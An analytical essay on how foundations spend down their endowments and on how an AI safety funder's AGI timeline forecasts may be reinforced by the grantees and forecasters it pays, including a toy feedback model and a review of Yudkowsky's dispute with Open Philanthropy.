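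The number of biomedical engineering departments in the United States more than tripled after 1991, to about 75. The Whitaker Foundation directly supported about 30 of them, and its president thought its example had encouraged others. Shu Chien, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Diego, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that without Whitaker the field would have taken 20 more years to get as far. That is one expert's guess, and advances in molecular biology and electronics were pushing the field forward anyway.

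The Whitaker Foundation began preparing other funders to take over in the mid-1990s. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Wallace H. Coulter Foundation started making grants in bioengineering, and in 2000 the NIH set up an institute for the field. That institute expected to give $270 million in 2006, about four times what Whitaker gave annually in its best years. Some grantees moved to the new funders as planned. Peter Ma, who worked on materials for growing new cartilage, said in *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005) that he hadn't been ready to compete for NIH money when Whitaker first supported him. But the handover wasn't complete. The foundation's president expected people to miss the grants for new faculty most, and some researchers worried that Whitaker had trained more bioengineers than the field could employ.

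Whitaker is a fairly good example of saving first and spending later. Its investments grew so much that it gave away about six times the original bequest, before adjusting for inflation, and it sped up its giving when the field seemed ready. However, nothing threatened to make its money worthless during the 15 years it waited. It also knew when it would need the cash, so as it neared closure it moved its money into corporate bonds and then US Treasury bonds. That way, a stock market fall couldn't leave it short of money for its last grants. A donor who holds AI shares and doesn't know when AGI will arrive can't time that switch nearly as well.

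### Atlantic's short runway

The Atlantic Philanthropies decided in 2002 to commit its whole endowment, nearly $4 billion, by the end of 2016 and to close by 2020. It planned to build up for two or three years, give about $400 million a year for a decade, and then wind down. Spreading $4 billion evenly over 14 years, with a 5% return, would give a budget of $404 million a year.

As the foundation's closing approached, the board replaced the planned gradual decline with a burst of large grants. The Atlantic Philanthropies (2015) calls this a change from a "diminuendo" to a "crescendo". The largest of the new commitments went to seven fellowship programs for people working on problems such as dementia and inequality. The programs were meant to continue long after the foundation closed.

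Atlantic had known its end date for a decade before it settled on these final grants. The delay was partly because it went through three chief executives in ten years. *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie, 2020), the foundation's own account, quotes the last of them saying that the runway was "just a little too short". One late project in Northern California ran into trouble from the start. It asked several organizations that had never worked together to prepare school students for health care jobs. The program officer in charge left a few months after Atlantic made the grants, and the foundation paid out most of a five-year budget in 18 months. Another late project, to raise money for clinics in poor areas, went well because Atlantic paid consultants who had helped with the design to stay on and work with the grantee.

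Keeping staff is a problem for any foundation with a closing date, since the people who know the grantees best also have to look for new jobs. Atlantic's former US director thought the foundation should have kept people a little longer so that grantmaking wasn't rushed. Atlantic created new organizations for a few of its program directors to run. An end date can also free people from office politics. McGee said that at Aaron Diamond, where everyone knew the job was temporary, staff could look closely at a problem without worrying about long-term job security.

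Atlantic's size made leaving difficult too. Outside the United States, some groups relied on it for most of their money. Its chief operating officer said that growing a nonprofit is much easier than shrinking one, and that a large funder leaves a larger hole. Atlantic tried several kinds of exit grant, which is a final grant meant to help an organization manage without the funder:

- **Endowments:** Atlantic decided against these because they cost too much. At a 5% payout, $1 million a year forever takes $20 million.
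- **One-time costs:** A building, new technology or a project with a fixed end doesn't need paying for again. A grant to hire staff raises a group's costs every year.
- **Matching grants:** These worked for strong fundraisers such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Smaller groups struggled, and some used up support they would have needed later, because many foundations fund a group for a few years and then move on.

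The most durable results were often laws and public programs, which don't need a foundation to keep them going. In Vietnam, Atlantic's grantees helped win a 2007 law requiring motorbike riders to wear helmets. By contrast, Lurie describes the future of work to abolish the US death penalty as uncertain, even though a group of funders working on it stayed together after Atlantic left.

### The Gates Foundation's 20 years

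The Gates Foundation, the world's largest private foundation, decided in 2025 to close in 2045. It plans to spend about $200 billion before then, an average of $10 billion a year. Bill Gates told Fortune that spending the money sooner "allows us to be very ambitious" about fighting disease and reducing deaths among mothers and children. The reason he gave did not involve a forecast about AI.

Twenty years is a short time for a foundation as large as the Gates Foundation to spend down, but it is long compared with current AI forecasts. If the median wait for AGI is five years from late 2026, and the chance of it arriving each year is constant, the foundation has about a 7% chance of closing before AGI arrives. Someone who holds that forecast and expects AGI to make poor countries rich would want the foundation to spend much faster, while someone who expects AGI in the 2050s would find the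 plan reasonable.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

All of these donors chose their own closing date and could plan backward from it. Whitaker announced its last round of grants three years before closing, and Atlantic made its last commitments about four years before. Both used the remaining time to look after what they had already funded. An AI safety funder can't schedule a final period without new grants, because it doesn't know when AGI will arrive. Assuming a constant yearly risk and a median arrival time of five years, there is about a one in three chance that AGI arrives within three years and an even chance that it arrives before a new five-year grant ends. The funder would do better to give shorter grants, or to pay for work that is useful at each stage, than to save the most important part for the end.

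The foundations that closed could also change their plans. Atlantic's board replaced its plan after ten years, and it could have chosen a later closing date. An AI safety funder that plans around the arrival of AGI can't postpone that deadline.

If a funder spends quickly and is right about when AGI will arrive, it hardly matters who funds its grantees afterward, because the work had to be finished by then anyway. But if AGI comes later than the funder expected, its grantees will need other funders to continue their work, and Whitaker's careful handover is then a better model than Markey's.

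AI safety is in a weak position here because Coefficient Giving supplies about half the field's money. Medical researchers could turn to the NIH, whose budget was far larger than anything a foundation could give. In AI safety, the most likely successor funders are donors whose wealth comes from AI companies, and some of the field's watchdogs won't take money from those companies or their executives. A funder that wants to spend quickly without relying entirely on its forecast should probably help those groups find other donors first.

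The evidence is skewed toward success because foundations that close well tend to commission histories, and their former staff and grantees supply most of the quotations. Even these accounts agree that getting started took years. Aaron Diamond lost two years to a legal fight, Markey took about four to make its first large research grants, and Atlantic went ten without a final plan. A donor who expects AGI around 2030 has about as much time left as these foundations took to get started.

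### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund is a smaller example from AI safety. It had made grants to researchers since 2017 and was short of money in 2023. In 2026, it announced that its managers were stepping back and that it would spend its remaining balance. It had no endowment and had never set an end date, so it resembles the other cases mainly in how it chose to close.

The manager who announced the closure gave several reasons. Few other funders made grants in AI safety when the fund began, but several funders now run large programs for technical research, policy and people changing careers. The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, so the manager who announced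 the closure had started to avoid certain grants.

The manager also doubted that a lack of time to evaluate applications was the main thing holding back AI safety funding. The manager thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others have missed, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to become one. This diagnosis differs from Muehlhauser's, but both could be right. Coefficient Giving needs people to move very large sums, while the Long-Term Future Fund mostly made small grants that depended on a few part-time managers' knowledge of the field.

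The manager decided against handing the fund's name to a new team because donors had trusted particular people, and a new team ought to earn its own reputation. The old managers will oversee the granting of about three-quarters of the remaining money, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which will support early projects and have its own leader. Most pending applications have moved to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission, and people with small projects will be able to apply to the new fund at any time.

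One of the old managers, Oliver Habryka, started Lightcone Commons, so the arrangement sends money to a colleague's organization. To limit the conflict of interest, Lightcone agreed to waive its usual 5% fee. The manager mentioned the fast pace of AI progress, but mainly to explain how much the field had changed since 2017. The manager didn't give an AGI date as a reason for closing.

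## How a funder's forecast could come back to it through its grantees

When Coefficient Giving explained in September 2026 why it was speeding up its AI grants, it wrote that "many experts have updated" toward earlier dates for transformative AI, but didn't name them. Coefficient Giving supplies about half of the field's philanthropic money, so some of these experts probably work for organizations it funds. If they took their timelines partly from Coefficient Giving, their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it seems.

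### The suspected loop

The loop needs five links:

1. The funder publishes its timeline or hints at it.
2. Applicants fit their proposals to that timeline.
3. The funder approves more of the people who share its view, and their organizations grow.
4. Those organizations publish forecasts, which the funder's staff and other readers count as expert opinion.
5. The funder moves its own timeline toward the experts', and the loop starts again.

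The forecast comes back to the funder only if every link holds. The first link is public, since the September announcement says that the head of AI grantmaking now has shorter timelines. The second is the hardest to observe, because outsiders rarely see proposals. The evidence for the last two is that Berger cited Epoch AI's index in March when he discussed the pace of progress, and that Coefficient Giving calls Epoch a "public source of truth" on where AI is heading.

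Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours gives some evidence on the third link. After she took over Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in late 2023, she decided many renewals quickly, using rough signs such as whether a researcher seemed to share the goal of preventing an AI takeover. That tests for concern about AI rather than timelines, but Cotra also sees a very strong correlation between being worried about AI and expecting it to speed up science and industry. A funder can therefore end up with grantees who expect fast change without asking them when they expect AGI.

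### Why grantees might agree with their funder

Selection is the simplest explanation, because it doesn't require anybody to change their mind. Suppose 100 people apply for grants, and half expect AGI by 2032 while the other half expect it after 2045. If the funder approves 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, it funds 30 people from the first and 10 from the second. In a survey, 75% of grantees would then expect AGI by 2032, compared with 50% of applicants.

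Deference means grantees move their own forecasts toward the funder's. This can be reasonable, since Cotra and her colleagues spent years on the question and most grantees have other work to do. In deliberate shading, by contrast, a grantee who expects AGI in 2034 writes 2032 in a proposal because urgency may help the proposal succeed.

Double counting is a mistake by the person who reads the forecasts. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who hear the same information from several sources and treat each repetition as new. In the model, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are, as well as on their accuracy. The best-connected organization in AI safety is probably its largest funder, so the funder's opinion could come back to it from many sources.

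Even people who reason perfectly can make a related mistake in an information cascade, where people do best to copy others and ignore their own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites patients who refused good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to expect AGI soon. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people concluded but not why. If Ann and Bob both say "soon", Carol should say "soon" even if her own evidence points the other way, because theirs outweighs it. Later people therefore learn nothing about her evidence from her answer, and they are in the same position she was. If people toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the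 time, however many people join. That is only slightly better than one person working alone, who would be wrong 30% of the time.

In this model, people can avoid the problem by sharing their evidence as well as their conclusions. AI forecasters often do this, and Cotra's 2020 report is an extreme example. Grant decisions are closer to the model, because applicants and other funders usually see only a yes or a no. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy had originally hoped to publish the grants it turned down, with its reasons, but gave up the idea.

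Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that cascades are also fragile. The people in them are only slightly better off copying others than following their own evidence, so a small piece of news can reverse the whole group. Sudden shifts in timelines are therefore weak evidence that the forecasters had strong independent reasons for their earlier view.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also affect when AGI arrives. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe 2018) calls science self-fulfilling when it helps to bring about what it describes. If forecasts that AGI is near persuade investors to put more money into AI companies, and the companies build it sooner as a result, the forecasts become more accurate. A funder that paid for those forecasts would be right to believe them, but it might regret funding them because they sped up AGI.

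Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, studied this use of forecasts in medicine, mainly in research on transplanting animal organs into people. Researchers in a new field use promises about the future to raise money and coordinate their work, often before they have a product. But many of the futures that biotechnology researchers described never arrived.

Coefficient Giving's grants are probably too small, compared with companies' spending on AI, to have much effect on when AGI arrives by this route, but Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our Funding* that many of its projects may help advance AI. Other safety grants could slow AI down, for instance by supporting regulation. The loop described above is a different problem because it can change a funder's beliefs without changing when AGI arrives.

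### A small model of the loop

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *E* be the median date that independent evidence supports, *F* the funder's median and *G* the median that its grantees report:

*F* = (1 − *w*)*E* + *wG*

*G* = (1 − *d*)*E* + *dF* − *b*

Here *w* is the weight that the funder gives to its grantees' forecasts, *d* is the weight that grantees give to the funder's, and *b* is the number of years by which grantees shade their answers. Solving the two equations gives

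*F* = *E* − *wb* ÷ (1 − *wd*)

Suppose the evidence supports 2036, both weights are 0.5, and grantees report a date two years earlier than they believe. The funder starts at 2036. The grantees agree but report 2034, so the funder moves halfway, to 2035. The grantees now believe 2035.5 and report 2033.5, which moves the funder to 2034.75. The steps keep shrinking, and the funder's forecast settles about 1.3 years too early.

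| Value of *w* and *d* | Funder's error if grantees shade by two years | Error if grantees also ignored the funder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 0.8 | 4.4 years | 1.6 years |

Circularity adds little error unless the funder and its grantees both give a lot of weight to each other's forecasts. If both weights are 0.5, most of the error comes from the funder believing the grantees' shaded answers the first time, but at 0.8 most of it comes from those answers influencing the grantees through the funder's forecast and then returning to the funder.

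If the evidence supports a ten-year wait, a funder following the logarithmic rule should spend about 7% of its capital a year. A forecast that is 1.3 years too short raises that to 8%, and one that is 4.4 years too short raises it to about 12%.

A policy group that wants to seem sober to government officials might instead report a later date than it believes, which would make *b* negative and lead the funder to spend too slowly. Selection has the same effect on *b* as shading. If the funder's grantees honestly expect AGI two years sooner than the evidence supports, *b* is 2.

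If *b* is zero, both medians equal *E*, and the loop causes no bias. But it can still make the funder too confident. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *c*. Together they are worth as much as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. If each has a typical error of six years, a funder who mistakes ten of them for independent will think their average is off by about 1.9 years, when the true figure is about 4.4. Such a funder might save too little for the chance that AGI comes late.

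A funder could avoid all this by setting *w* to zero, but it would then miss whatever its grantees know that it doesn't. The model leaves that knowledge out by giving the funder and its grantees the same evidence.

### Who pays the forecasters

Four groups produce much of the evidence that AI safety funders discuss, and they depend on Coefficient Giving to very different degrees.

| Group | Main known funders | Connection to Coefficient Giving |
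| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, about $48M since June 2022 | Gave about 96% of the donations with listed amounts |
| METR | The Audacious Project, foundations, pooled funds and individuals | Not named among its supporters |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving, at least $11.4M | A major funder |
| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor | No direct grant listed |

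Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists an October 2026 payment of $22.7 million, about a third of the $68 million three-year renewal. The other donors with listed amounts have given about $2.2 million in total. Epoch also works for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and investment firms such as Bridgewater, but it doesn't list what they pay, so Coefficient Giving's share of its income is somewhat below 96%. Before taking on a partner, Epoch considers whether it will have full editorial independence. It owns AI and chip stocks, which gives it a small financial interest in AI's success.

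METR says its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) says the money would pay for tests of how well AI systems can act on their own. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it tests. Coefficient Giving isn't on METR's published list of supporters, but the list is incomplete, so METR may still have received money from it.

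Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) describes two grants to the institute totaling $10.1 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes another $1.07 million for a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. Coefficient Giving says it closed its separate forecasting fund on March 30, 2026, and now makes its main forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for transformative AI. This moves some decisions about who forecasts AI closer to people who already make grants on the expectation that AI will be transformative.

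In September 2025 the AI Futures Project reported $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). It says on its website that most of its money comes from that fund and "a major individual donor", whom it does not name. Moskovitz began paying for part of the fund's main round in 2026, so any future grants from it to the AI Futures Project and METR could include his money.

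Prediction platforms aren't fully separate from funders either. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to Metaculus, the site whose 2039 median Cook used, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus*.

People also move between these organizations. Cotra left Coefficient Giving for METR. METR's staff page also lists Ryan Greenblatt, whom Coefficient Giving described in September as the chief scientist of Redwood Research, one of its grantees. Cotra used Greenblatt's definition of AI that beats the best human experts in her latest forecast. Brendan Halstead, a lead author of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, took part in MATS, which Coefficient Giving funds. None of this is improper, and a small field needs experienced people, but these ties make their forecasts more likely to share assumptions, regardless of who pays them.

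When staff leave, a funder can also become less able to check forecasts itself. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Karnofsky had driven much of Open Philanthropy's timelines research, and that leadership's demand for it weakened after he left. She thought that under different leaders, the organization would probably have paid an outside group to do that research from the start. Now that Karnofsky and Cotra have both left, Coefficient Giving may give more weight to outsiders' forecasts, which would mean a higher *w*.

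### Paying for disagreement

Funding for the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) doesn't pay only for forecasts it likes. Answers from superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament moved the forecast from Cotra's model to about 2090, and Open Philanthropy awarded the institute a $75,000 prize for the write-up. Open Philanthropy also gave $150,000 to bring together forecasters who disagree about AI risk and work out why they disagree.

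The tournament led to a healthier loop, in which a grantee's forecast changed the funder's plans but the money funded tests that models could fail. Participants expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years. According to the institute's chief executive, that partly inspired Open Philanthropy to call for harder ones. Cotra ran the program, which made $25 million in grants for tests of AI agents.

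*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* estimates that effective altruist donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting and argues that it has produced few visible results. Its author also warns that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will overrate it. The institute's chief executive replied that many of its clients' decisions are confidential, so it has mainly shown evidence of its impact to its funders. That may be unavoidable, but it means that almost no one except the funders can judge whether the forecasts they pay for are useful.

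The chief executive also said that most forecasters have so far substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities. Cotra's 2020 forecast was too late as well. If the loop were driven by people shading their forecasts toward earlier dates, it should have produced dates that were too early, so this record is evidence against that kind of loop. Grantees may still have deferred to the funder, since deferring to a late forecast would have made their own forecasts late too.

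### Evidence from outside the loop

Benchmark scores are the evidence least influenced by a funder's forecast, because a grant cannot make a model pass a test. But people still have to judge what a score implies about AGI, and many of them start from the same result. METR's *Why donate?* reports that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months for six years, and calls this research central to forecasts of AI's impact.

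Suppose several forecasters extend that trend from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a working year. That is about eight doublings, which would take 4.7 years at seven months each. If the true doubling time is five months, the eight doublings take 3.3 years, and all the forecasts are 1.3 years too late, even if the forecasters have entirely different donors.

Company revenue comes from customers, so this evidence doesn't pass through grantees either. It shows what people will pay for AI now, which is only loosely related to when AI could do all intellectual work. Market prices have the advantage that investors lose money when they are wrong. MacAskill and Davidson think these prices don't reflect a coming intelligence explosion. If they're right, markets give a funder a reason to doubt very short timelines. Prediction markets are a more direct source of AGI forecasts. *The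 Ghost in the Goalpost*, a blog post, quotes a 40% chance of AGI by 2030 on Kalshi, though such prices change daily and depend on how each market defines AGI. Investors aren't completely outside the feedback loop, since some of them are Epoch's clients.

Forecasters funded by other sources are useful mainly when they also have separate evidence. The AI Futures Project has no listed grant from Coefficient Giving, but the sharp change in its forecast in November relied on METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Neither organization is known to depend on Coefficient Giving, so the change is hard to attribute to the funder. However, METR's estimate and the change in forecast are closer to one new piece of evidence than to two, because the second relied on the first.

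### What "many experts" is worth

The claim in the September announcement is probably true, but it adds little to the announcement's other evidence. The head of AI grantmaking gives four reasons of their own for expecting AI sooner. Three of them (capabilities, coding agents and company revenue) don't depend on grantees' opinions, although Coefficient Giving pays for some of the measurement. The fourth, personal use of AI, is weaker evidence. In a randomized trial, METR found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI helped them, though they were using older tools.

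The timing also helps Coefficient Giving's case. In mid-August the AI Futures Project reported almost no change in its timelines, so its November forecast can't have been part of what the funder was describing in September. The group has other donors, and it moved the same way two months later and explained why. That supports the September claim better than unnamed experts do.

The claim would be stronger if it included how many members of a fixed group had changed their minds. A funder that talks to different people each year can hear earlier dates just because its contacts have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Coefficient Giving already funds, avoids this problem by surveying the same experts repeatedly. Those experts were fairly cautious in 2025. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario, according to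 *Introducing LEAP* (2025). A change in that figure would be hard to attribute to a change in who was asked.

### What a funder could do about it

Each cause of agreement needs its own test, and a funder the size of Coefficient Giving could run all of these cheaply.

| Cause | How to test for it | How to reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | Compare the timelines of successful and rejected applicants | Follow a fixed panel chosen without regard to timelines |
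| Deference | Ask people for a date before and after showing them the funder's | Collect outside forecasts before publishing one |
| Shading | Compare anonymous answers with signed ones | Judge each proposal under several arrival dates |
| Double counting | Trace each forecast back to its data | Count independent sources instead of people |

An outside group would have to run the anonymous survey, because a grantee who expects to need a renewal won't fully trust the funder's promise of anonymity. Judging proposals under several AGI dates may be the most useful change. If a project is worth paying for whether AGI arrives in 2029 or 2040, the applicant gains nothing by pretending to be sure of 2029. A project that makes sense under only one date can still get money, but the grantmaker then knows that its value depends on that date.

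Funders can protect forecasters by making them less dependent on one donor. METR says it relies on a wide range of donors to keep its evaluations independent and trustworthy. Epoch would struggle to copy this, since another donor would have to give more than $20 million a year to match Coefficient Giving. A long grant is an easier remedy. Epoch's three-year renewal gives it some time to publish unwelcome results, although the pressure could return as the next funding decision approaches.

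Criticism from people outside the field can help correct errors that funders and grantees might both miss. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the panel's 23% as the probability of rapid progress, when it was a prediction about how the panel would vote. The institute corrected its report after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*).

Written predictions would help too. Brown and Michael describe a common tendency to reshape old expectations to fit what happened, which makes it easy to misremember who was right. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already record predictions about the outcomes of their grants and often check them later. They could do the same for timelines, and write down in advance what would make them expect AGI later. They could start with revenue, since OpenAI's had reportedly been flat for two months by December. Two months may mean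 very little, but a funder that expects AGI sooner when revenue surges should also know how long a stall would have to last before it changed its forecast to a later date.

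## Did Open Philanthropy's timelines shape what its grantees said?

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting a bad forecast decide who got money. He described a loop between funders and forecasters that made AGI seem further away, because researchers who expected it soon had to make their case to a funder that didn't. People who suspect such a loop usually worry that it makes AGI seem closer than it is.

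He posted the charge on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and asked insiders to correct him. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, took two reports as typical of the funder's thinking. One was Cotra's 2020 forecast, with its median 30 years away. The other was Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks Carlsmith got such a low number by splitting the catastrophe into stages and multiplying their probabilities. (Six stages at 60% each come to just under 5%, although each one looks likely.)

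### What Yudkowsky says applicants heard

His most specific evidence is his memory of a conversation. He wrote that Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that the two reports represented the organization's view, and that this view would determine whether his research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got funding. Applicants, he wrote, should therefore "address ourselves to those premises if we wanted funding." He gave no names or date.

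An applicant could address the 30-year premise without accepting it by arguing that it was wrong, as Yudkowsky did in his 2021 critique of Cotra's method. He thinks the critique had almost no effect on Open Philanthropy, but he doesn't say that MIRI changed its forecasts to please anyone. He was freer to disagree than most applicants. He has said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would have enough savings to speak his mind.

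For other researchers, he suspected a mixture of selection and people knowing "where their bread is buttered", but had no estimate of how much each contributed.

To change his mind, Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or had Open Philanthropy's reputation behind them, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He chose that cutoff because he thinks ChatGPT made short timelines respectable, so holding them afterward took no courage. He did not consider it enough that Open Philanthropy tolerated dissent or conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

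### What people near the funder believed

Some replies support Yudkowsky. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a former researcher at CHAI, an academic AI safety center that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin reasonably summarized Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020. The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022 had expected transformative AI even later than Cotra did. In November 2021 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, 39 years away. This fits Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly had longer timelines. But the same person thought the chance of arrival by 2036 was at least 10%, and could sympathize with someone who said 40% or 50%. They now think transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031.

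Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford held up less well. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked colleagues to draw curves showing how likely AGI was by each year. The eight medians, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The group's median was 2034, 16 years before Cotra's 2050. Participants didn't see each other's curves, so the three who chose 2034 hadn't copied one another, though colleagues who talk every day can still share assumptions.

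These researchers did not control Open Philanthropy's budget, so their forecasts are weak evidence of where its money went. MacAskill's reply is more relevant. He recalled that in 2017 close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years. He had the impression that people around the organization generally had shorter timelines than the one in Cotra's report.

One commenter suggested why outsiders might not have known this. The commenter recalled attending a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others who heard their views would decide AI was important to get involved in without also seeing that it was dangerous. If this memory is accurate, some of the best-connected people in the field let outsiders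 think they expected AI later than they did, for reasons unrelated to grants. Another reader wished that people in this position would publish hashes, which are short codes computed from a text that let its writer prove later what the text said.

A cynic could also suspect that Open Philanthropy held back Davidson's model, which argued for shorter timelines, until it was safe to publish, since it came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on the model replied that the basic argument was already in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that a nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT. The year in between went on new features, feedback and checks. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for work that pointed to shorter timelines at about the time its head of AI risk was giving even odds for 2060. This does not meet Yudkowsky's standard, since an unpublished spreadsheet had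 neither moved money nor received publicity.

### Whether the 30-year median controlled the money

A funder can have a long median timeline and still spend most of its money preparing for early AGI. Suppose it thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI comes within 15 years. A grant that does 8 units of good in that case and none otherwise has an expected value of 2 units. A grant that does 2 units of good only if AGI comes later has an expected value of 1.5. The funder should choose the first grant, even though it thinks AGI within 15 years is unlikely.

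A commenter named Buck said many Open Philanthropy staff paid extra attention to scenarios with early AGI and a high risk of losing control of it, because they thought they could do more good in them. Buck had the sense that most of the AI safety money funded work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than the figures Yudkowsky cited. The former CHAI researcher agreed that the long median timeline had made little difference to grants for technical research.

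Buck gave this as his impression and didn't list any grants to support it. Karnofsky's 2016 announcement is better evidence that early AGI dates mattered, because he wrote it nine years before the dispute. But it doesn't show which dates staff had in mind when they later chose among applicants.

Yudkowsky was unmoved, arguing that when a funder thinks AI is probably far off and harmless but pays for papers "just in case", those papers tend to do more harm than good. One commenter called this a poor description of how the staff thought. The argument had mostly shifted from which forecasts had guided the grants to whether the grants had helped, which a record of the staff's timelines couldn't settle.

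MIRI's own funding doesn't settle the question either, because Open Philanthropy's concern for its reputation could explain a small grant without any disagreement about timelines. According to another commenter, Open Philanthropy's write-up of a grant to MIRI said that staff could have justified anything from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard a rumor that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy worried about its own credibility.

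In 2020, moving the median forecast from 2050 to 2034 would have raised the spending rate under the logarithmic rule from about 2.3% to about 5% a year. But Open Philanthropy was short of suitable longtermist grants, so adopting the Oxford group's median probably wouldn't have doubled its spending.

Open Philanthropy's former head of AI risk work had spent a lot of time asking what it should do if it had ten, five or three years left before AGI. In their experience, people with the shortest timelines often wanted it to put less effort into policy and to maximize the amount of money it gave away. The former head did not wish it had done more of this, even assuming that AGI was now one year away. They were judging their own record, which may have biased their conclusion.

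### Whether grantees adjusted their views

The former CHAI researcher gave the best example of a funder trying to prevent deference. While at CHAI, they asked somebody from Open Philanthropy for an opinion, who declined because they didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs." The researcher found this frustrating and argued that CHAI's staff were too opinionated to adopt a funder's views without question.

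This is the opposite of what Yudkowsky remembers hearing, but both memories could be right. Different employees may have handled the problem differently. Staff also had less to hide once Cotra's draft was circulating, since an applicant could read it.

The researcher admitted that grantees might have conformed anyway, and said that some communities certainly deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal. The researcher guessed that they deferred more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money, and that many LessWrong readers deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason. This guess is testable in principle, because if reputation was the cause, people who never applied for a grant should have moved toward Open Philanthropy's forecast as much as its grantees did.

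The report had influence partly because readers who wanted a detailed public forecast had few alternatives. Karnofsky wrote in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* that machine learning researchers had reviewed it and that experts in other fields had reviewed related reports. Some of these reviewers had significant disagreements, and he acknowledged that no robust expert consensus supported even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

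Even so, people who used Cotra's method could reach a very different date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. In his case, Open Philanthropy influenced his method more than his conclusion.

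Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, called Yudkowsky's account of the beliefs overstated but "directionally correct". He found it somewhat confounding that the reports came from a big funder, but thought the benefit of making the reasoning public mattered more. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest but thought they had failed to notice how hard it is to keep their beliefs from drifting toward "what plays well with our funders and friends". This feedback loop runs through Open Philanthropy's donors and social circle, whereas the one in his original charge ran through its grantees.

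### The essay contests

Yudkowsky's other evidence came from a contest for essays challenging Open Philanthropy's views on AI. The FTX Future Fund had started a similar contest in 2022, and Open Philanthropy ran its own in 2023 after FTX collapsed. Yudkowsky said it was predictable that Open Philanthropy would give all the money to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. He reasoned that anyone else who wanted its money could predict this too.

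He didn't list the winners. The commenter who answered him didn't dispute which way they leaned, but thought Open Philanthropy would never have held the contest if FTX hadn't started one. The commenter also had the impression that the staff weren't excited about the entries. The Forecasting Research Institute's $75,000 prize for the write-up that moved Cotra's median to about 2090 didn't come up in this exchange, but it fits the pattern too.

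If every prize did go to one side, the judges may have been biased, but the result also depends on the mix of entries. Suppose a contest with a large number of equally good entries awards five prizes. If half the entries argue for later dates or lower risk, the chance that all five prizes go to that half is about 3%. If 80% of the entries do, the chance is about 33%. Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require counting the losing essays as well as the winners, and having someone judge their quality without knowing which had won.

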